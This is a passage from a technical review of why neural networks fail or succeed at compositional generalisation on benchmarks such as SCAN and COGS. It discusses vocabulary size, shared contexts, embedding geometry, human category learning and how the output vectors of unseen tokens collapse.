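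The argument holds only if the network stores phrases. Patel and colleagues kept the number of training commands the same, so a network that memorised whole commands would have had about as much to store with 100 verbs as with three. Networks seem to work with phrases, since they recombine familiar ones almost perfectly on the random split.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version of the same idea for neural networks in general, to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and then, after much more training, suddenly generalises. Training pushes the network to give correct answers higher scores, which takes larger weights, while weight decay penalises large weights. The network therefore ends up relying on whichever internal mechanism produces the highest scores for a given size of weights. A memorising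 mechanism has to store each new example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while a general mechanism already handles the new examples. The two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and above it the network ends up relying on the general one.

This theory predicts that if a network has already found the general solution, further training on a dataset well below the critical size should make it go back to memorising. A simple preference for rules would not predict this. Varma and colleagues tested the prediction and observed this return to memorising.

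Something similar happens on SCAN. Patel and colleagues trained a Transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then continued training it on the original "add jump" set. The network generalised very poorly to "jump", even though it had just been trained on data that favour the rule. When they froze the encoder and decoder and trained only the input and output layers, it was nearly perfect. The rule was still available in the frozen weights, but the original set's three other verbs weren't enough to keep the network using it when all the weights could change. The parallel with Varma's theory is loose, since that theory is about classifiers and the number of examples rather than verbs.

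Even if memorising is easy on the original split, a stronger penalty on the weights might still lead a network to learn the rule. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, tested this with two-layer Transformers by switching weight decay on and off at different points in training. On a toy task, where a network must apply two learned substitutions in a row, the result depended heavily on timing. Weight decay during the right quarter of training gave 93% accuracy on unseen combinations, while weight decay only at the start gave 15%, which is chance. On "add jump", no schedule produced a network that composed the new verb. These networks may be unable to learn the rule from this training set, whatever the penalty.

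#### Two tests of the memorisation argument

If memorisation is the problem, repeating the same examples should make it worse. Zhou and colleagues tested this on GeoQuery, a set of 880 English questions about US geography paired with formal queries. They kept the training set and the number of steps the same and changed only the order of the examples. In one version, the network spent the first fifth of training on a random fifth of the examples, and the rest were added gradually. In another, the early examples covered only a fifth of the entities, such as state names. On the harder of two splits, accuracy fell from 42% to 25% in the first version and to under 2% in the second. A training set twenty times larger reduced these drops, but starting with few entities still lowered accuracy by 16 points.

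The final training set was identical in all these runs, so every count in Conditions 1 and 2B was too. A condition on what the training set contains can't capture an effect of the order in which the network sees the examples.

The other test is stronger evidence against Condition 1. Zhou and colleagues also copied the entire vocabulary, function words included, and rewrote the whole training set in each copy, so "walk left twice" also appears as "walk2 left2 twice2". The copies never mix, so "twice2" occurs only with "walk2", "run2" and the other words of its own copy, and no function gains an argument. On the "around right" split, "walk around X" still occurs only with "left", and "walk2 around2 X" only with "left2". With 200 copies, the Transformer's accuracy nevertheless rose from 19.86% to 95.50%.

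Condition 1, as Jiang and colleagues worded it, requires many arguments for the function itself, but here each function still had only one direction. The memorisation argument fits this case better. A network that stores phrases now has 200 times as many to store, while a single mechanism could handle all the copies. This also fits the earlier suggestion to count arguments across families of similar functions, since "around" and "around2" do the same thing with different words. Zhou and colleagues didn't report results for this method on "add jump", so it's unclear whether it would help with a word that appears only on its own.

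Adding words and adding data can both improve accuracy. For "around right", accuracy was 73.0% with the 2x set, 96.1% when Zhou and colleagues used the 20x vocabulary but cut the data back to the size of the 2x set, and 99.4% with the full 20x set. On GeoQuery, the larger vocabulary at the smaller size scored 43.6%, slightly below the 2x set's 45.9%, and the full 20x set scored 47.9%. With a fixed amount of data, more words means fewer examples of each, which seems to have cancelled the benefit on GeoQuery. The lopsided sets of Patel and colleagues seem to have failed for the same reason.

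### The same pattern outside SCAN

Vocabulary size has a similar effect on a task with no English words. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small language models from scratch to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens. The model sees a triple such as "tok13 tok49 tok49", which follows the rule ABB, and then the first two tokens of a new triple. It has to supply the third token.

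To test whether a model represented the rule itself, researchers changed its internal activity at the end of the first triple to carry the average pattern for the opposite rule, then counted how often the answer switched to the one that rule would give. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens the answer never switched, with 100 it switched 5% of the time, and from 500 upward it switched almost always. Training on more examples or more rules also made switching more frequent. With 100 tokens, going from two rules to ten raised the rate from 5% to 95%.

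The models with 100 tokens and two rules still answered ordinary test items correctly, so they had found some shortcut. Li and Webb exposed one by giving tokens fixed roles in training, so that some stood only for A and others only for B, and then reversing the roles in the test. When every token had a fixed role, models with a vocabulary of 100 did well on ordinary items but failed the reversed ones, while models with a larger vocabulary passed both. The models with 50 and 100 tokens also developed the abstract representation when trained much longer, which resembles grokking, so any threshold depends on how long the network trains.

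*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tests vision networks on unseen combinations of visual properties and finds accuracy drops of 27% to 95%. Training on more images of the same combinations didn't fix this. Training on more distinct values for a property helped, even with the amount of data held fixed, as did training on a wider range of combinations.

### Separating the two conditions

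In nearly all the verb-adding experiments, each new verb appears both as a bare command and inside longer ones, so adding verbs helps to meet Conditions 1 and 2B at the same time. The lopsided training sets of Patel and colleagues partly separate the two. Every verb appeared as a bare command, so "jump" shared that context with as many known words as before, but most of those words had only one composed command each, and accuracy was poor. Sharing the bare command with many words is therefore not enough when few of them are well represented in the functions to be generalised. Condition 2B implies this because it counts only words that the function has taken as arguments.

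Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, come closer to varying 2B alone, although they don't describe their work in those terms. They used a SCAN-like language with eight verbs, where each command joins two phrases, as in "squat twice and crawl left". In training, one verb never appeared in the first phrase of an "and" command, and the other seven appeared there equally often. In the test, the missing verb was always in the first phrase. (For "after", the two places are swapped.)

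The first phrase thus had seven known verbs in every version, which kept Condition 1 constant. The versions differed in the second phrase, where the restricted verb did appear. In the hardest version it was the only verb there, and other versions added more verbs until all eight occurred equally often. The restricted verb therefore shared that context with zero, one, three or seven of the known verbs.

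Accuracy rose with each increase in the number of shared verbs for a Transformer, a recurrent network and a convolutional network. It was poor with one shared verb, the Transformer reached about 80% with three, and the networks did well with all seven. By this measure, the number of shared known words matters on its own, as 2B suggests.

Wold and colleagues measure this difference by entropy, which is higher when the verbs in the second phrase are more varied. It is 0 bits when the same verb always appears there and 3 bits when all eight are equally common. They also raised entropy by allowing all eight verbs in the second phrase from the start and making their frequencies more even. At 2 bits, the Transformer scored close to 100% with this method and about 80% with four equally common verbs.

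The verb frequencies help explain the gap. At 2 bits with all eight verbs present, the restricted verb fills the place in about 63% of commands and each of the others in about 5%, so a training set of 6,000 commands still has over 300 with each known verb. The Transformer apparently did better with seven rarer known verbs than with three common ones, as long as none was very rare. This pattern isn't general, since adding verbs gave the bigger gain for the recurrent and convolutional networks.

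The Transformer performed about the same with 3,000, 4,000 and 6,000 distinct commands at each level of entropy, and larger models didn't do better.

This is not a clean test of 2B. The restricted verb took "left", "twice" and every other modifier in the second phrase, just as the known verbs did in the first, so by an ordinary count it shared many functions with them from the start. The networks still failed when no other verb appeared in the second phrase. They seem to have treated "X left" in the first phrase and "X left" in the second as separate functions, at least until other verbs appeared in both phrases.

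Condition 1 can also vary alone, most clearly in an experiment by Loula and colleagues. They kept "jump" a familiar verb throughout and changed only the number of verbs the model had seen with "around right". One verb other than "jump" was enough for the model to apply "around right" to "jump", and a second and third added very little.

Each verb appeared in about 1,100 training commands, so even a model trained with one verb saw many examples. Performance fell when Loula and colleagues reduced that number. With a single verb, accuracy was about 70% at 64 commands and peaked at 512. They took this gradual improvement as a sign that the network was collecting evidence about particular cases instead of working out a rule.

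None of these studies ran the more direct test, which would use invented verbs that appear with "twice" but never alone. Patel and colleagues included the bare command for every known verb in all their training sets, and Jiang and colleagues' method of copying words also copies the bare commands.

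## How many functions the new word shares with known words

A model can also infer what kind of word a new word is when it appears in many of the same contexts as one known word (Condition 2A). Researchers have tested this condition less directly than the number of known words. The SCAN experiment that comes closest to testing it keeps the number of known verbs at three and uses "jump" in more contexts during training.

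### Showing "jump" in a few commands

Lake and Baroni ran this experiment in 2018 with the network that had done best on "add jump", a one-layer LSTM with attention (a mechanism that lets the decoder use information from individual words of the command). They added a few composed "jump" commands to the training set, tested on others, and averaged the results over five runs, each with a different choice of commands. The bare command and the composed ones together made up a tenth of the examples presented to the network in training.

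| Composed "jump" commands in training | Accuracy on other "jump" commands |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% |
| 8 | 38.3% |
| 16 | 77.8% |
| 32 | 88.4% |

Even 32 commands are less than half a percent of the 7,706 that the grammar allows. Lake and Baroni nevertheless saw the result as evidence against the network, because accuracy rose gradually. If the network had lacked only a hint that "jump" behaves like "walk", a handful of commands should have raised accuracy to nearly 100% at once.

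Some of the climb may come from familiarity with particular phrases. Apart from the bare word, "jump" can occur in 20 phrases, such as "jump left" and "jump around right twice", and almost every composed command joins one of these, or the bare word, to another phrase with "and" or "after". If the added commands were a random sample, 8 of them would contain about 7 of the 20 phrases, 16 would contain about 12, and 32 would contain about 16. A network that could reuse any "jump" phrase it had seen, anywhere in a command, but couldn't build a new one would then get roughly 36%, 57% and 82% of the test commands right, respectively.

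The LSTM's score with 8 commands is about what this phrase collector would get. With 16 commands, the LSTM scored about 20 points higher than the collector would, so by then it was probably building "jump" phrases that were not in its training data. This is only an estimate, because a real network may well fail to reuse a phrase that appeared in a single command. By this estimate, sharing about a dozen phrases with "walk", "look" and "run" let the LSTM generalize "jump" largely but not fully. For comparison, "left" and "right" share ten patterns in the "around right" split.

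However, the experiment doesn't isolate Condition 2A, because each added command also puts the symbol JUMP into a longer output. The "turn left" result suggests that familiarity with the output symbol can be enough by itself.

It matters that "jump" itself appears in the added functions. Moisio and colleagues kept "jump" isolated and gave the known verbs more shared functions, up to 90 invented patterns like "opposite" and "around", each with its own order of turns and actions. With ten added verbs in training, the 90 patterns raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14%. With 90 added verbs, they lowered it from 93% to 76%. The training sets were all about the same size, so more patterns meant fewer examples of each, and this reduction outweighed the benefit of the extra patterns once there were plenty of verbs.

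### A new word in a single sentence

Lake and Baroni also tested a new word in translation. They trained an LSTM on 10,000 short English sentences that began with phrases like "I am" or "they are", and their French translations. They added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", translated as "je suis daxiste", and then tested "daxy" in eight other sentences, including "you are not daxy" and "he is very daxy". The network translated only "he is daxy" correctly. It did equally well with 100 copies, but got none right with one or ten.

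The constructions themselves were familiar, since each had occurred with 22 different predicates on average. The network also translated a better-known word, "tired", correctly in all eight test constructions, although only one of them had occurred with "tired" in training. "Tired" had appeared in 80 different constructions in training. So 80 shared constructions were enough and one wasn't, but the gap between those numbers is wide and the test had only eight sentences.

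"I am" also gives little evidence that "daxy" is an adjective, because nouns and participles can follow it too. English allows "I am leaving" but not "I am very leaving", so a cautious learner who had heard only "I am daxy" would have reason to hesitate over "very daxy". But this ambiguity doesn't explain why the network also got "you are daxy" wrong.

In SCAN, a single command can be enough if there are many known verbs. Patel and colleagues found this with networks trained on 100 verbs and shown "jump" only once, inside a longer command. In the most complex of the four commands they used, the output contains JUMP four times, mixed with WALK and LTURN, so the network has to infer which symbol belongs to the new word as well as what kind of word it is.

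In this set-up, "jump" shares hardly any functions with any one known verb, so Condition 2A is about as weak as it can be. Condition 2B is strong because there are 100 known verbs, and the networks succeeded. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' claim that a model needs only one of the two conditions.

### Nouns with one role and nouns with none

Some test words in COGS appear in training in only one role in a sentence, like "hedgehog", which is always a subject. Others, like "shark", appear only as a bare entry, the word by itself next to its meaning. Kim and Linzen's 2020 Transformer did about five times as well on common nouns with one role in training as on those with none (87% against 17% for subjects, 31% against 6% for objects), even though each noun had appeared in one context, counting a bare entry as a context.

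*Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* suggests a reason for this.

This 2026 analysis trains no model. It collects sentence templates and word pairings from the COGS training set, then checks which test sentences they cover as it merges more argument positions, sentence structures and words. Once it treats positions such as subject and object as interchangeable, the templates and pairings cover 99.8% to 100% of the sentences in which a word changes position. The five types that test a word seen in training only as a bare entry stay uncovered however it merges sentence structures, and reach 100% only when it also merges words into classes.

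A learner who sees "hedgehog" as a subject needs to assume only that subjects and objects take the same words. A learner who sees "shark" alone must first decide that it is a noun. The analysis shows which assumptions would be enough, but a trained network may well rely on others.

The number of known words also differs between types of bare entry. According to Patel and colleagues, the COGS training set has bare entries for 40 common nouns, 20 proper nouns and 80 verbs that also appear in its sentences. "Shark" therefore shares its one context with 40 known common nouns, and "Paula" with 20 known proper nouns. The 2020 Transformer scored zero on "Paula", but the smaller class may not be the only reason, because *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* reports that proper nouns as objects were generally harder than the other lexical types.

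A parser can still learn from bare entries. The one in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* scores 100% on both kinds of word.

Moisio and colleagues describe experiments from 2025 in which Jabbar and colleagues changed the data so that the test word's contexts no longer resembled those of other words in its class. This made lexical generalisation harder, as Condition 2 predicts. Jabbar and colleagues used the result in a larger argument that the structural cases in COGS aren't a well-posed test, but Moisio and colleagues reject that argument.

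### Adults learning categories from shared contexts

Psychologists have varied the overlap between contexts more systematically than machine learning researchers have. Reeder, Newport and Aslin (2013), in *From shared contexts to syntactic categories*, had adults listen to sentences of meaningless invented words such as "spad", "flairb" and "tomber". The core of each sentence was an A-word, an X-word and a B-word, in that order. There were three words of each type, which gives 27 combinations. Optional words at either end kept listeners from relying on a word's place in the sentence.

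Reeder and colleagues tested whether listeners would treat the three X-words as one category. They withheld some of the 27 combinations, then asked listeners to rate sentences from 1 (definitely not from this language) to 5 (definitely from it). Each version had 16 to 24 participants.

| What listeners heard | Sentences they had heard | New grammatical sentences | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
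| 18 combinations, every X-word with all A- and B-words | 3.78 | 3.69 | 2.58 |
| 9 combinations, every X-word with all A- and B-words | 3.54 | 3.47 | 2.74 |
| 9 combinations, each X-word with two A-words and two B-words | 3.79 | 3.48 | 2.85 |
| The same 9 combinations, three times as often | 4.01 | 3.46 | 2.01 |

Halving the number of combinations made no difference as long as the X-words kept all their neighbours in common, and listeners rated new sentences about as highly as ones they had heard. In the third version, any two X-words shared only one A-word and one B-word, and listeners rated new sentences about 0.3 points lower than familiar ones. They still clearly preferred new grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, so they had become more cautious but continued to treat the X-words as one category.

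Hearing the same incomplete set three times as often widened the gap to 0.55. Reeder and colleagues explain that learners treat a missing context as accidental at first, but as deliberate once it has been missing often enough. Repetition should then make a learner less willing to extend a word to new contexts. This is a reason for caution about the extra copies of "jump" in SCAN, although Lake and Baroni's networks did worse without them.

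A further set of experiments with 64 people closely resembles "add jump". Reeder and colleagues added a fourth X-word, which listeners heard only between one particular A-word and one particular B-word. The other three X-words followed the same four designs as before. When those three overlapped fully and listeners had heard many combinations, the listeners readily accepted the new word in other contexts. They accepted it less readily as the combinations became sparser and the gaps more consistent.

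The original "add jump" training set also provides three known words and one shared context, and there the networks scored about zero. The comparison with adults isn't quite fair to the networks, because adults already know a whole language, and judging that a sentence sounds right is easier than producing a string of up to 48 actions without an error. But it does show that these counts can be enough for some learners.

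### Transformers that start with broad categories

The amount of overlap a network needs may also change during training. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained small Transformers on an artificial grammar and saved them every 1,000 steps. These models predict the next token of a single string, so they aren't sequence-to-sequence models.

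Each sentence in the grammar has one word from each of the categories M, N, P and Q, in that order, and each category has 40 words. N, P and Q each divide into two halves, and the N, P and Q words in a sentence must come from matching halves. P and Q divide further into quarters of ten words, which must also match, so only ten of the 40 Q-words can follow any given P-word.

The models learned the broad categories first. In one model, P-words and Q-words had separated by step 24,000, the halves by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000. A hundred models with different random starting points learned the categories in the same order, as did models trained on versions of the grammar that rearranged M, N and P.

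Before a model had learned the finer divisions, it over-generalised. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model at step 15,000 that had to continue a sentence allowing only ten of the 40 Q-words. The 40 words it ranked highest were exactly the Q-words, with some forbidden ones above some permitted ones. It had never seen the forbidden Q-words in that position, but it had never seen N-words or P-words there either, and it ranked those lower.

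Two Q-words from different halves share very few contexts. They never follow the same N-word or P-word, and have in common only the M-words further back and their place in the order. Early in training, this slight overlap was enough for the model to treat them alike. With more training, it came to treat them differently, much as the adults in Reeder's experiments became stricter with more listening.

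The Q-words resemble "jump" only partly, because each occurs in about 8,000 of the grammar's 320,000 sentences, while "jump" has one context. The models also represent each word with only four numbers, and networks this small may have to learn coarse distinctions first. Still, the result makes it hard to name a fixed number of shared functions that is enough, because the models treated the same words in the same data as equivalent at one training step but not at a later one.

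### Why the number depends on the functions

Adults who knew three words of the category needed only one shared context, as did networks that knew 100 verbs. Networks that knew three verbs gained almost nothing from one context and needed about a dozen phrases. The number of known words explains part of this difference, but contexts also differ in how informative they are.

Suppose a learner is deciding whether a new word is a verb. Let *p* be the probability that a verb appears in a certain context and *q* the probability that another kind of item does. By Bayes' rule, seeing the new word in that context multiplies the odds that it is a verb by *p*/*q*. If verbs and other items are equally likely to appear there, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however many such contexts the learner sees. If verbs are twice as likely to appear, ten independent contexts multiply the odds by 1,024.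 If almost nothing but a verb fits, one context is nearly enough to identify the word as a verb.

The context in Reeder's last experiments was informative in this way, since only X-words ever came between an A-word and a B-word. The context for "hedgehog" was informative too, because a sentence with "a hedgehog" as its subject shows that the word is a common noun. A bare entry in COGS is much less informative, because nouns, names and verbs all have bare entries, and only the form of the meaning next to the word distinguishes them.

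How much a learner can infer from the bare command "jump" in SCAN depends on what it compares. Every SCAN command can stand alone, so "jump" has this in common with all 13,203 other commands in the "add jump" training set.

Of those 13,203 commands, only 27 can take "twice", so a learner that compares whole strings learns almost nothing from the context. A learner that compares single words learns much more, because the only other words that ever stand alone are "walk", "look" and "run".

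Patel and colleagues found little difference between putting "jump" alone in the training set and putting in "jump twice", even though "jump twice" gives far more information about "jump". This held whether the networks had learned three verbs or 100. For these networks, a more informative example didn't make up for having learned few verbs.

A context can also be too narrow to help, because if it nearly always contains the same word, a learner has little to compare that word with. In *Lexical category acquisition is facilitated by uncertainty in distributional co-occurrences*, Cassani, Grimm and colleagues (2018) counted the contexts of words in transcripts of English speech to children and had an algorithm assign each word to the category of the words with the most similar counts. The algorithm did better on frequent words and words with diverse contexts, and worse on words that were easy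 to predict from their contexts.

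## How the network represents the new word and produces its output

Counts of words and contexts predict fairly well when a network will apply "X twice" to "jump", but they don't explain how it does so. Two things must work correctly inside the network.

The encoder first looks up the embedding of "jump". An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that the network learns for each input word. Training has adjusted the weights of the layers that carry out "twice" to the embeddings of "walk", "look" and "run". These layers will handle "jump" correctly only if its embedding resembles those three in the ways that affect the layers' output.

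Then the decoder has to write JUMP. Its current state is a vector, and each output symbol has its own vector, called its unembedding. At each step, the decoder scores every symbol by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To write the second JUMP of "JUMP JUMP", the decoder must give JUMP the highest score in a position where JUMP was never the right answer in training.

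### Where "jump" lies among the verbs

In 2018, Lake and Baroni compared the states of their LSTM's encoder after different commands by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. The closest command to "run" was "look", at 0.73, followed by "walk" at 0.65. The closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, followed by "walk" at 0.13 and "turn right" at 0.12. Likewise, "run twice" had a similarity of 0.72 to "look twice", while the best match for "jump twice" was "walk and walk", at 0.19. In a network trained on the random split, where "jump" occurs in all kinds of commands, the neighbours of "jump" resembled those of "run".

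Patel and colleagues found that the average distance between the embedding of "jump" and those of the other verbs shrank as they added verbs to the training set. This held for both Transformers and LSTMs and on all three distance measures they tried. They found the same in Colors, a much smaller dataset with 14 training examples, where the isolated word is "zup".

Zhou and colleagues compared a Transformer trained on the original "add jump" set with one trained on the "20x" set, which has 60 extra verbs. For each network, they located the four verbs along the two directions in which the embeddings of the whole vocabulary vary most.

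| Verb | Original set, direction 1 | Original set, direction 2 | 20x set, direction 1 | 20x set, direction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jump | −0.84 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| walk | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| look | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| run | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.75 | −0.10 |

Without the extra verbs, "jump" lies at −0.84 on direction 1, far from the other three, which lie between 0.02 and 0.75. With the extra verbs, all four lie between 0.41 and 0.75. Positions on direction 2 change much less, and "jump" is level with "walk" there even without the extra verbs.

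Distances in the plane of the two directions give a fairer summary. In the original network, "jump" is on average 1.25 away from the other three verbs, which are on average 0.74 from each other. In the 20x network the figures are 0.31 and 0.49, so "jump" has gone from an outlier to an ordinary member of the group. (The directions differ between the two networks, so only comparisons within one network mean much.)

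### Does being close cause the success?

Adding verbs both brings the embeddings closer together and raises accuracy, so the two effects would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Patel and colleagues offer the embeddings only as a possible reason for the improvement, and do not explain why the embeddings end up where they do.

Distance is also a crude measure because it counts every number in the vector equally, while a layer may respond to only a few directions. The vector for "jump" could be close to the vector for "walk" and still differ in the one direction that matters for "twice".

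Patel and colleagues came closer to an answer when they moved a Transformer from 50 verbs back to the original "add jump" set, because they changed which parts of the network could be adjusted while keeping the data the same. The Transformer generalised to "jump" only when its encoder and decoder were frozen. Freezing them means the network can fit the bare command "jump" only by adjusting the vectors for the input word and the output symbol. Patel and colleagues hypothesise that this makes the task simple, since the network only has to align the new word with the verbs it has already learned. If the encoder and decoder can also change, the network can treat "jump" as a special case.

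Both runs used the same starting weights and examples, so the difference in accuracy must come from which weights training could change. This is good evidence that the network succeeds when training fits the new word into a structure that already exists. It doesn't show that the input embedding is the part that matters, because training could also change the output layer.

*Inducing Systematicity in Transformers by Attending to Structurally Quantized Embeddings* (2024) describes a Transformer that groups words by their structural role and gives each group a shared vector. An extra training penalty keeps the attention outputs computed from a word's own embedding close to those computed from the shared vector. On a doubled version of the "add jump" set, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 99.4%, and on "around right" it rose from 69.5% to 99.6%. The training data were the same in each comparison, so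 making the network treat similar words alike raised accuracy. On COGS, accuracy rose only from 82.6% to 83.4%.

Moisio and colleagues conclude that compositional representations are necessary but not sufficient for compositional behaviour, citing three studies in which networks had such representations and still failed to behave compositionally. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022), in *CTL++*, examined whether they are necessary, using a task built from simple functions on symbols. They divided the functions into groups and tested networks on combinations across groups that training had left out. The symbols produced by functions from different groups had compatible representations when a network generalised, but not when it failed.

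#### Measuring whether composition is preserved

A network could have similar embeddings for "jump" and "walk" but build "jump twice" differently from "walk twice". An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tried to measure how consistently a network builds such phrases. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves operations, so combining two things and then mapping the result gives the same answer as mapping each and then combining. In a network, some fixed operation should therefore turn the vector for "jump" into the vector for "jump twice", and the same operation should work for every other verb. An and Du train a small auxiliary model to perform that operation. The homomorphism error is this model's average squared error in predicting the combined vector.

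One study trained small decoder-only Transformers, which continue a single string and have no separate encoder, on a SCAN-like language. It inserted up to 15 meaningless tokens, such as "foo", into the training commands to make learning harder. As the number of tokens rose from 0 to 15, accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, and the homomorphism error for modifiers such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve fitted to the error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the error to the training objective lowered the error and raised accuracy slightly but consistently (p = 0.023).

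These results provide little evidence about "add jump" because none of the test commands used a held-out verb. The test commands were instead longer than the training ones, with 5 to 12 verbs each.

The measure also has a weakness in the version An and Du use for training, where the auxiliary model could reach zero error whatever the network had learned. They define the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the network's vectors for "jump" and "twice", and this version gives the auxiliary model exactly those two vectors, so it only has to average them. The gain in accuracy may therefore come from some side effect of the penalty.

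### Writing JUMP in a new position

Training also adjusts the unembeddings. When the correct next symbol is WALK, the update moves WALK's unembedding towards the decoder's current state and moves every other symbol's unembedding away from it, in proportion to the probability the network gave that symbol.

In the "add jump" training set, only the bare command pulls JUMP towards any state. The other 13,203 commands push it away from the states in which the decoder writes an action after a turn or repeats an action, which are the positions where the test requires JUMP. The pushes fade once the network gives JUMP almost no probability there, but by then its score is already low. In effect, the network has learned that a command of more than one word never produces JUMP, which is the wrong rule that Li, Zhao and colleagues give as an example.

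#### Errors of verb and errors of structure

Jiang and colleagues call an output a primitive error if it has the right structure but the wrong verb, and a structural error if its actions are arranged wrongly. On the original "add jump" set, their Transformer made about three times as many structural errors as primitive ones, though both shares varied by about 20 percentage points between runs.

An embedding unlike any the layers were trained on seems to disrupt how the network processes the rest of the command. For example, given "jump around left and run thrice", the network produced the structure of "jump around left and run". It got "run thrice" wrong even though that phrase was thoroughly familiar from training and didn't contain the new word. If the network only had trouble writing JUMP, it would make mostly primitive errors.

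The outputs often lacked JUMP and also had the wrong structure. About 80% contained no JUMP, and at most 23% had the right structure with the wrong verb. If both counts cover the same runs, more than half of all outputs must have had both problems.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to correct only the output side. Children tend to assume that an unfamiliar word doesn't refer to something they already have a word for, which psychologists call mutual exclusivity. To imitate this, Jiang and colleagues changed one word in a training command and penalised the network for giving the original command's output. For example, the network should not produce the output for "walk left twice" when given "look left twice".

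Penalizing familiar outputs didn't help on the original "add jump" set, where accuracy fell from 3.5% to 1.9%. A second version of the penalty, added on top of the invented verbs, raised accuracy from 64% to 74%, with a spread of about 20 points between runs. Primitive errors almost disappeared, at 0.16%, but structural errors still affected 26% of commands. The penalty evidently stops the network from writing WALK for "jump", but it doesn't help it arrange the actions correctly.

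#### The "turn left" split

Lake and Baroni attribute their networks' success on "turn left" to familiarity with the action LTURN. According to the grammar, LTURN appears in the output of 13,147 of the 19,702 distinct commands in the "turn left" training set, or two thirds, while JUMP appears in the output of only one distinct command in the "add jump" training set.

The comparison is confounded, however, because the two splits also differ in their inputs. "Jump" is a new word, while "turn" and "left" both occur in many other training commands, such as "turn right twice" and "walk left twice", and only their combination is isolated. The network could therefore have relied on familiar embeddings as well as a familiar action.

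In the run with median accuracy, the network made 45 errors on the 1,208 test commands. All were on commands joined by "and" or "after" in which one half was either plain "turn left" (22 errors) or "turn left thrice" (23). Oddly, it handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but missed the shorter "jump right and turn left".

#### Relabelling "jump" as WALK

In a tighter test, Patel and colleagues kept the commands in the "add jump" split unchanged but replaced JUMP with WALK in every training and test output. "Jump" was still a new word that appeared only on its own in training, but its action now appeared in thousands of composed training outputs. A Transformer scored almost 100%.

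Patel and colleagues ran the test in response to a 2021 study by Shi and colleagues, which added new words such as "jump_0" to SCAN. The new words all had the output JUMP, and "jump" itself appeared in composed training commands. Patel and colleagues argue that this doesn't test generalising from a single example, because the network has already seen the output symbol in combinations.

The relabelled set has the same counts as the original for Conditions 1, 2A and 2B. "X twice" still appears with three verbs, and the bare command is still the only context that "jump" shares with them. Yet accuracy rises from almost zero to almost perfect, which suggests that the network must also be able to produce the new argument's output where the function requires it.

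Showing the symbol in many composed outputs met this requirement in the WALK test. Adding enough verbs also works, even though JUMP still appears only on its own. With 100 verbs, the decoder can hardly treat the position after LTURN as a choice among a few fixed symbols, so it may learn to write whichever symbol belongs to the verb in the command. This is a guess, because the measurements of distance between verbs cover the input embeddings, not the vectors for the output symbols.

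The WALK result could have another explanation. Relabelling makes "jump" a synonym of "walk", so the network may fit both bare commands most easily by giving the two words nearly the same embedding. It would then process "jump twice" much like "walk twice". The experiment therefore changes the evidence about the input word as well as the familiarity of the output. A cleaner version would give "jump" an output symbol that is familiar from composed outputs but doesn't belong to another verb that takes "twice".

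### Symbols that never appear in training outputs

JUMP appears once in training, but some tests require output symbols that never appear there. According to Moisio and colleagues, two of the three structural types in COGS require variable names that are absent from the training set, which makes them practically impossible for a sequence-to-sequence model. A score of zero on those types is therefore weak evidence that the model can't handle the structure.

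Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied the simplest version of the problem, in which a model must copy its input. The model is trained on pairs such as A → A, B → B and C → C, then tested on D → D, where D never appeared in training. They analysed a single attention layer that uses the same vector for a token's embedding and unembedding, a common arrangement called tying. They proved that, as the vectors get longer, early training stops reducing the error on D, even though it still reduces the error on A, B and C.

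Each training example changes the weights along directions set by its own token. In a space with many dimensions, the randomly chosen vectors of different tokens are almost at right angles, so what the layer learns about copying A has almost no effect on D.

They also proved that one extra trainable number per attention head fixes this. The number scales the identity matrix, which passes any vector through unchanged, so raising the number to help copy A also helps copy every other token, including D. Copying mechanisms can help on SCAN too, but there the network must also learn that "jump" corresponds to a different symbol, JUMP.

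#### Why the vectors of unseen tokens collapse

When there are several unseen tokens, a model also has to tell them apart. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found that training makes this harder because the unembeddings of tokens that never appear as outputs become nearly identical.

Their lemma covers a softmax classifier trained by gradient descent, with a penalty that shrinks the weights. Take two labels that never occur in the data, with unembeddings *u* and *v*. Let η be the learning rate (the size of each update), λ the strength of the penalty, and *r* the greatest length the network's state vector can have. Let *p* be the highest probability that the network gives to either label on any training example. If *u*′ and *v*′ are the vectors after one update, then

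‖*u*′ − *v*′‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ + η*r*²*p*) ‖*u* − *v*‖.

The double bars mean length, so this bounds the distance between the two vectors after the update. The vectors always move closer when *r*²*p* < λ, which happens once the model fits its data well and gives absent labels almost no probability.

Suppose the two vectors are 1 apart, with η = 0.1, λ = 0.01, *r* = 1 and *p* = 0.001. The factor is 1 − 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.9991, so after one update the vectors are at most 0.9991 apart. If the values stay the same, this bound shrinks by the same factor at every step, to 0.41 after 1,000 steps and about 0.01 after 5,000.

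The two terms in the factor come from the two parts of the update. The penalty shrinks both vectors, and therefore the difference between them, which gives −ηλ. The other part pushes each vector away from the current state in proportion to its label's probability. If the two probabilities differ, the pushes differ too and could drive the vectors apart. The proof accounts for this with the term +η*r*²*p*.

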